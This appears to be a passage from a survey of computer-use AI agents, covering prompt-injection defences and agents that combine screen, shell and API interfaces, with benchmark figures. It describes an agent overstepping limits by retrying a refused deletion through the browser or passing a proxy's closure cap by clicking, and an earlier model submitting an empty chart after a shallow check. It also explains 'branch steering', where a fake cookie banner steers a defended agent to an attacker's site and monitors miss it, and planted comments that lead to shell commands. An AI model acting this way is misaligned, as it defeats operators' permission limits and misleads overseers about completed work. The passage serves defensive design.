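| Average per plan | Typed tools (AgentDojo) | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
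| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of a computer-use plan is fallbacks that don't run. They matter, because the same small screen model completed 35 of 60 OSWorld tasks within three attempts using the full planning method, and 11 using a simpler one.

Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the defence. With the defence, it completed 62 of them (57%) within five attempts and 31 (28%) on a single attempt. The 57% figure assumes that something can recognise which of the five plans worked, so a company that runs each job once should expect a rate closer to 28%.

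The plan also leaves one opening for attackers, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie banner. The quarantined model then detects a banner and returns the position of the fake button, and the click opens the attacker's website. The attacker adds no steps to the program, but uses false screen content to steer it into its existing branch for closing cookie banners.

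CaMeL's policies don't help much here, since a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code, and using a second model as a check. The comparison caught the fake banner in one type of advertisement but missed it in another, and the second model couldn't reliably distinguish fake banners from real ones without also disrupting harmless tasks. The defence still rules out many attacks. For example, an attacker can't make the agent email a password unless the plan already has a branch that sends one.

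### One protected step at a time

Secure-CUA is designed to keep this protection without planning the whole job in advance. Before each action, it covers the untrusted parts of the page with labelled placeholders. The planner is given the rest of the page and writes a short program for the next action only. The program fixes which questions an isolated model will answer about the hidden content and what the answers may affect. In the shop example, the review can supply the text to type but can't change which field it goes into. The system then looks for that field on the covered page, where the misleading advertisement isn't visible.

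Choudhary and colleagues tested this on 400 WebArena tasks with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, running each task five times per model. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of the runs, almost as many as an agent with no defence (55.12%). The computer-use version of CaMeL completed 13.17%, or about 24% of the undefended agent's total. That share is fairly close to the 28% that Claude retained on a single attempt at OSWorld, though the tests differ. Replanning at every step therefore seems to recover most of the completed tasks that planning in advance loses.

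These runs contained no attacks, so they measure only how much the defence hinders the agent. The evidence for its security is a proof, which assumes that the system correctly identifies everything on the page that an attacker could have written. This is feasible on the help desk's website, because the page's code can mark customers' comments as untrusted. The old accounting program sends back only a picture, so the system would have to work out from the pixels which parts to hide.

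## Giving one agent several interfaces

No single interface suits the whole job if some of the help desk's stale tickets are about refunds. The agent can find and close the tickets through the API, but it has to issue the refunds in the old accounting program, which it sees only as a picture.

Many researchers therefore want agents to have several interfaces and use whichever suits the next step. The comparisons on desktop and phone tasks support this, since neither the screen nor commands worked better on every kind of task. The hard part is choosing which interface to use. The model can choose at each step, a developer can fix the choice for each type of operation (for example, by sending all ticket changes through the API), or a coordinating model can divide the job among specialist agents that each have one interface.

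### When a second interface lowers the score

An extra interface can make an agent worse. When Chen and colleagues gave four screen agents a shell as well in the HybridCUA experiments, all four agents' OSWorld scores fell, by 2.5 to 11.5 points. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same with structured tools in *ToolCUA*, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 61.9% of tasks with the screen alone and 48.4% when it also had tools.

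Training can reverse the effect. Before training, access to a shell as well as the screen cut the score of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 38.8% to 18.4%. Chen and colleagues trained two copies of it on the same practice tasks, one with only the screen and one with both. The screen-only copy reached 50.4% in an average of 22.1 steps, and the copy with both reached 53.6% in 14.0. The model that Hu and colleagues trained gained a similar 3.9 points from having tools. In both cases, success rose slightly and the number of steps fell by more. Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old, so current models may use several interfaces better without special training.

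### CoAct-1: an orchestrator and two specialists

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) leaves the choice of interface to a separate agent. This orchestrator plans the job and assigns each part to one of two specialists, but doesn't operate the computer itself. The programmer writes and runs Python or shell scripts, and the GUI operator clicks and types. When a specialist finishes its part, the orchestrator gets a summary of the work and a new screenshot. The specialist starts its next part with an empty memory.

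CoAct-1 completed 60.76% of OSWorld's tasks, against 55.98% for its closest rival. Screen agents have since passed that score, but the study's comparison of CoAct-1 with its own components is still useful. The programmer alone completed 35.73% of the tasks and the GUI operator alone completed 50.68%, so combining them added about ten percentage points to the better score. More than half of that gain came from tasks in office software.

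The result depended heavily on the orchestrator. When Song and colleagues replaced its model, OpenAI's o3, with the smaller o4-mini, the score fell to 43.43%, below what the GUI operator scored without a programmer. Bad delegation can therefore lower the score by more than a second interface raises it.

Stronger models may need less of this kind of management. Bechard and colleagues compared their single terminal agent with a pair in which one agent planned and another carried out the plan. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed 74.8% of tasks and the single agent completed 72.7%, but the pair cost 43% more. With Opus 4.6, the two designs scored almost the same.

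### Qwen-UI-Agent: one model with every action

*Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), by Alibaba's MAI-UI Team, describes a model that chooses which interface to use. Its actions include clicks and keystrokes, `cli_command` for shell commands, `api_call` for outside services, and `ask_user` for missing information or approval. It can request several actions at once, such as moving an object on the screen and then running a command to check its new position. After a command, the model gets both the printed output and a new screenshot.

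Commands made up 40.7% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55.1% on OSWorld 2.0. In one task, the agent had to find a particular photo among many. It wrote a script that placed all the candidates on one sheet, then looked at them together instead of opening each file.

Another task was to score at least 100 in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The obstacles moved too fast for the model to decide on every jump, so it wrote a program that watched the screen and pressed the keys. The model watched the program fail, corrected its timing and changed how it detected obstacles when the game switched from day to night. The program eventually scored 156. The agent needed code to react in time and access to the screen to detect the obstacles.

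Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Its share of commands shows only how often it used them. To measure how much they helped, researchers would have to run the same model with the screen alone. The *StateAct* paper reports that its system, which puts program state "before pixels", raised one 31-billion-parameter model's score from 66.9 to 81.1 on the same benchmark, but this gain reflects the whole design, not only the choice of interface.

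### PhoneHarness: commands first, screen second

The phone agent in *PhoneHarness* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is instructed to use a reliable command or structured tool when one can do the task, and the screen otherwise. The main model still has to judge which commands are reliable. For work on the screen, it gives a second model a limited sub-task, such as finding a film in an app.

The researchers tested the model Seed2.0-Pro on 124 tasks, once on its own and once in PhoneHarness, where it filled both roles.

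| Kind of task | Tasks | Model alone | PhoneHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device settings and personal data | 30 | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| One app, mainly on the screen | 30 | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Work with tools such as email or web search | 35 | 28.6% | 74.3% |
| Several apps | 29 | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| All tasks | 124 | 62.1% | 75.0% |

PhoneHarness completed 16 more tasks overall. Its net gain came from the tool tasks, because it gained four tasks on device settings but lost four in single apps. Much of the improvement may therefore come from coverage, since the model alone didn't have the harness's email, search and document tools. Good routing may also have helped. MobileClaw, another harness with tools but no such routing rule, completed only 48.6% of the tool tasks, though it may differ in other ways. Li and colleagues also built the benchmark to go with their harness.

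As in CoAct-1, the choice of model in charge had a large effect on task completion. With the same model controlling the screen, PhoneHarness completed 74.8% of tasks with DeepSeek V4 flash in charge and 57.3% with HY3-preview. With DeepSeek still in charge, changing the screen model shifted the completion rate by only six percentage points.

### A terminal and a browser on ServiceNow

Bechard and colleagues' enterprise study gives the clearest evidence of how much could be gained by choosing the right agent for each task. With Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the web agent missed, the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent missed, and both solved another 188. Someone who always picked the right agent would therefore complete 294 of the 330 tasks, or 89.1%.

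The researchers then gave one agent both interfaces and advised it to prefer the terminal for working with data. The table shows success rates and the average cost per task.

| Model | Terminal | Web | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.6% ($0.78) | 72.4% ($4.49) | 72.1% ($3.02) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.1% ($1.94) | 77.6% ($4.21) | 83.0% ($2.57) |

With Sonnet, the second interface quadrupled the terminal agent's cost and gained nothing. Suppose the agent still solves the 188 tasks that both specialists solved, and picks the right interface for a share s of the 106 that only one solved. Then:

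success rate = (188 + 106s) / 330

Tossing a coin for each task (s = 0.5) would give 73.0%, so on this simple model Sonnet chose no better than chance.

Despite the advice, Sonnet made 82% of its calls to the browser. The browser was sometimes the right choice. The agent could act as another user through the browser menu, which the terminal agent never managed, and it read a dashboard chart by looking up the dashboard's address through the API and then opening the page.

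But when it had to filter a list, it spent 30 to 50 browser calls on the filter menu and often ran out of turns. The terminal agent put the conditions straight into a web address, which took only a few calls. On the hypothetical help desk, such a request might look like this:

```
GET /tickets?status=open&idle=90d
```

The hybrid agent also wasted browser calls on sorting lists and ordering from the catalogue. Other agents choose interfaces out of habit too. Hou and colleagues' agents, for example, mostly stayed with MCP.

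Opus chose better, completing about 13 more tasks with both interfaces than with the terminal alone, at an extra cost of roughly $16 per additional success. This four-point lead is less than twice the standard error of either score, so some of it may be luck.

The 89.1% ceiling is probably too high as well. An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will solve some of them only once, so counting the better of two attempts at each task would raise the score even if both used the terminal.

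Bechard and colleagues recommend using the terminal by default and the browser for tasks that depend on a browser session, on values that only the page displays, or on a button with no matching API operation. They think this captures most of the benefit, but they didn't test it. Acting as another user is the clearest case for the browser, but it accounts for only ten of the 330 tasks. So at least 41 of the 51 tasks that only the web agent solved were of other kinds, on which terminal agents did about as well or better on average. A rule based on the type of task would miss most of these. An agent might solve more of them by trying the terminal first, checking the result and switching to the browser only if the attempt failed, provided it hadn't left the work half done.

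### Turning screen steps into tools

An agent that fills in the same form every day could turn the repeated clicks and typing into a tool. Hu and colleagues had a model study recordings of successful screen tasks and define tools to replace parts of them, such as `chrome_open_language_settings`. These tools existed only in training examples, which used recorded screenshots as their results, so no agent could run them.

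Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) went further in September with DroidTool, which builds tools for Android apps and is described in *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*. One model proposes operations, such as editing a note, and others specify them, write them in Python, test them on an emulated phone and repair failures. The tools change an app's database, files or settings directly instead of replaying recorded taps. To do this, DroidTool relies on documents in which human experts describe how the app stores its data.

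These tools are awkward to test separately because, for example, a deletion tool needs something to delete. DroidTool therefore tests related tools in order, creating an entry, reading it and then deleting it. With this method, 113 of 121 proposed tools passed, compared with 82 when each was tested separately.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 Flash three times on 335 tasks with each set of actions:

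| Actions available | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | 74.7% | 8.13 |
| Screen, with self-written instructions | 71.4% | 8.31 |
| Screen and general commands | 77.0% | 7.83 |
| Screen and generated tools | 79.2% | 6.50 |

The tools cut the number of steps by a fifth. The success rate was 2.2 points higher with them than with general commands, but results vary enough between runs that this could be chance. Lee and colleagues leave measuring the effort of creating the tools to future work, so it isn't clear how often an agent must reuse a tool to make it worth creating. The tools can also bypass the app's own checks.

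Generated tools don't always help. In Lou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o packaged browser actions into tools, but these barely changed success rates. A simpler method is to let an agent keep its own notes and scripts. When Bechard and colleagues tried this with Sonnet 4.6 using a terminal, the average cost of a ServiceNow task fell from $0.78 to $0.44, and success rose by 3.4 points.

### The price of combination

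Each interface comes with its own instructions, which take up context along with the screenshots and command output. Like tool search, PhoneHarness limits this by loading a skill's details only when the model needs them. Delegation keeps each specialist's history out of the others' context, but the orchestrator then depends on summaries, which can omit an instruction, as compaction can.

Two interfaces to the same data can also conflict. In one of Qwen-UI-Agent's tasks, a script had added a chart to a file, but a copy of the application was still running and would have overwritten the script's change. An earlier version of the model checked only that a chart existed and submitted an empty one. After further training, the model reopened the file, found the problem and closed the old copy. On the help desk, a page that loaded before the script ran may still show 40 open tickets, and an agent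 that relies on that page could message every owner again.

Permissions are harder to keep consistent across several interfaces. Suppose the API account can't delete tickets, but the browser is logged in as an employee who can. If the API refuses a deletion, the agent may try it in the browser. Similarly, if a proxy stops the agent after it closes 50 tickets through the API but doesn't count clicks, the agent can close more on the website. The company should give both interfaces the same restricted account and, if possible, have the help desk software count the closures.

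A second interface also lets an attacker do more with planted instructions. A comment that the agent reads in the browser could lead it to run a shell command, which an agent with only the browser couldn't do.

PhoneHarness uses the same safety labels for tasks on every interface: safe to complete, confirm first, or never do automatically. In its exploratory safety tests, the agents refused dangerous actions 80% to 90% of the time, depending on which two models the researchers paired. At those rates, the labels can't replace limits on the account.
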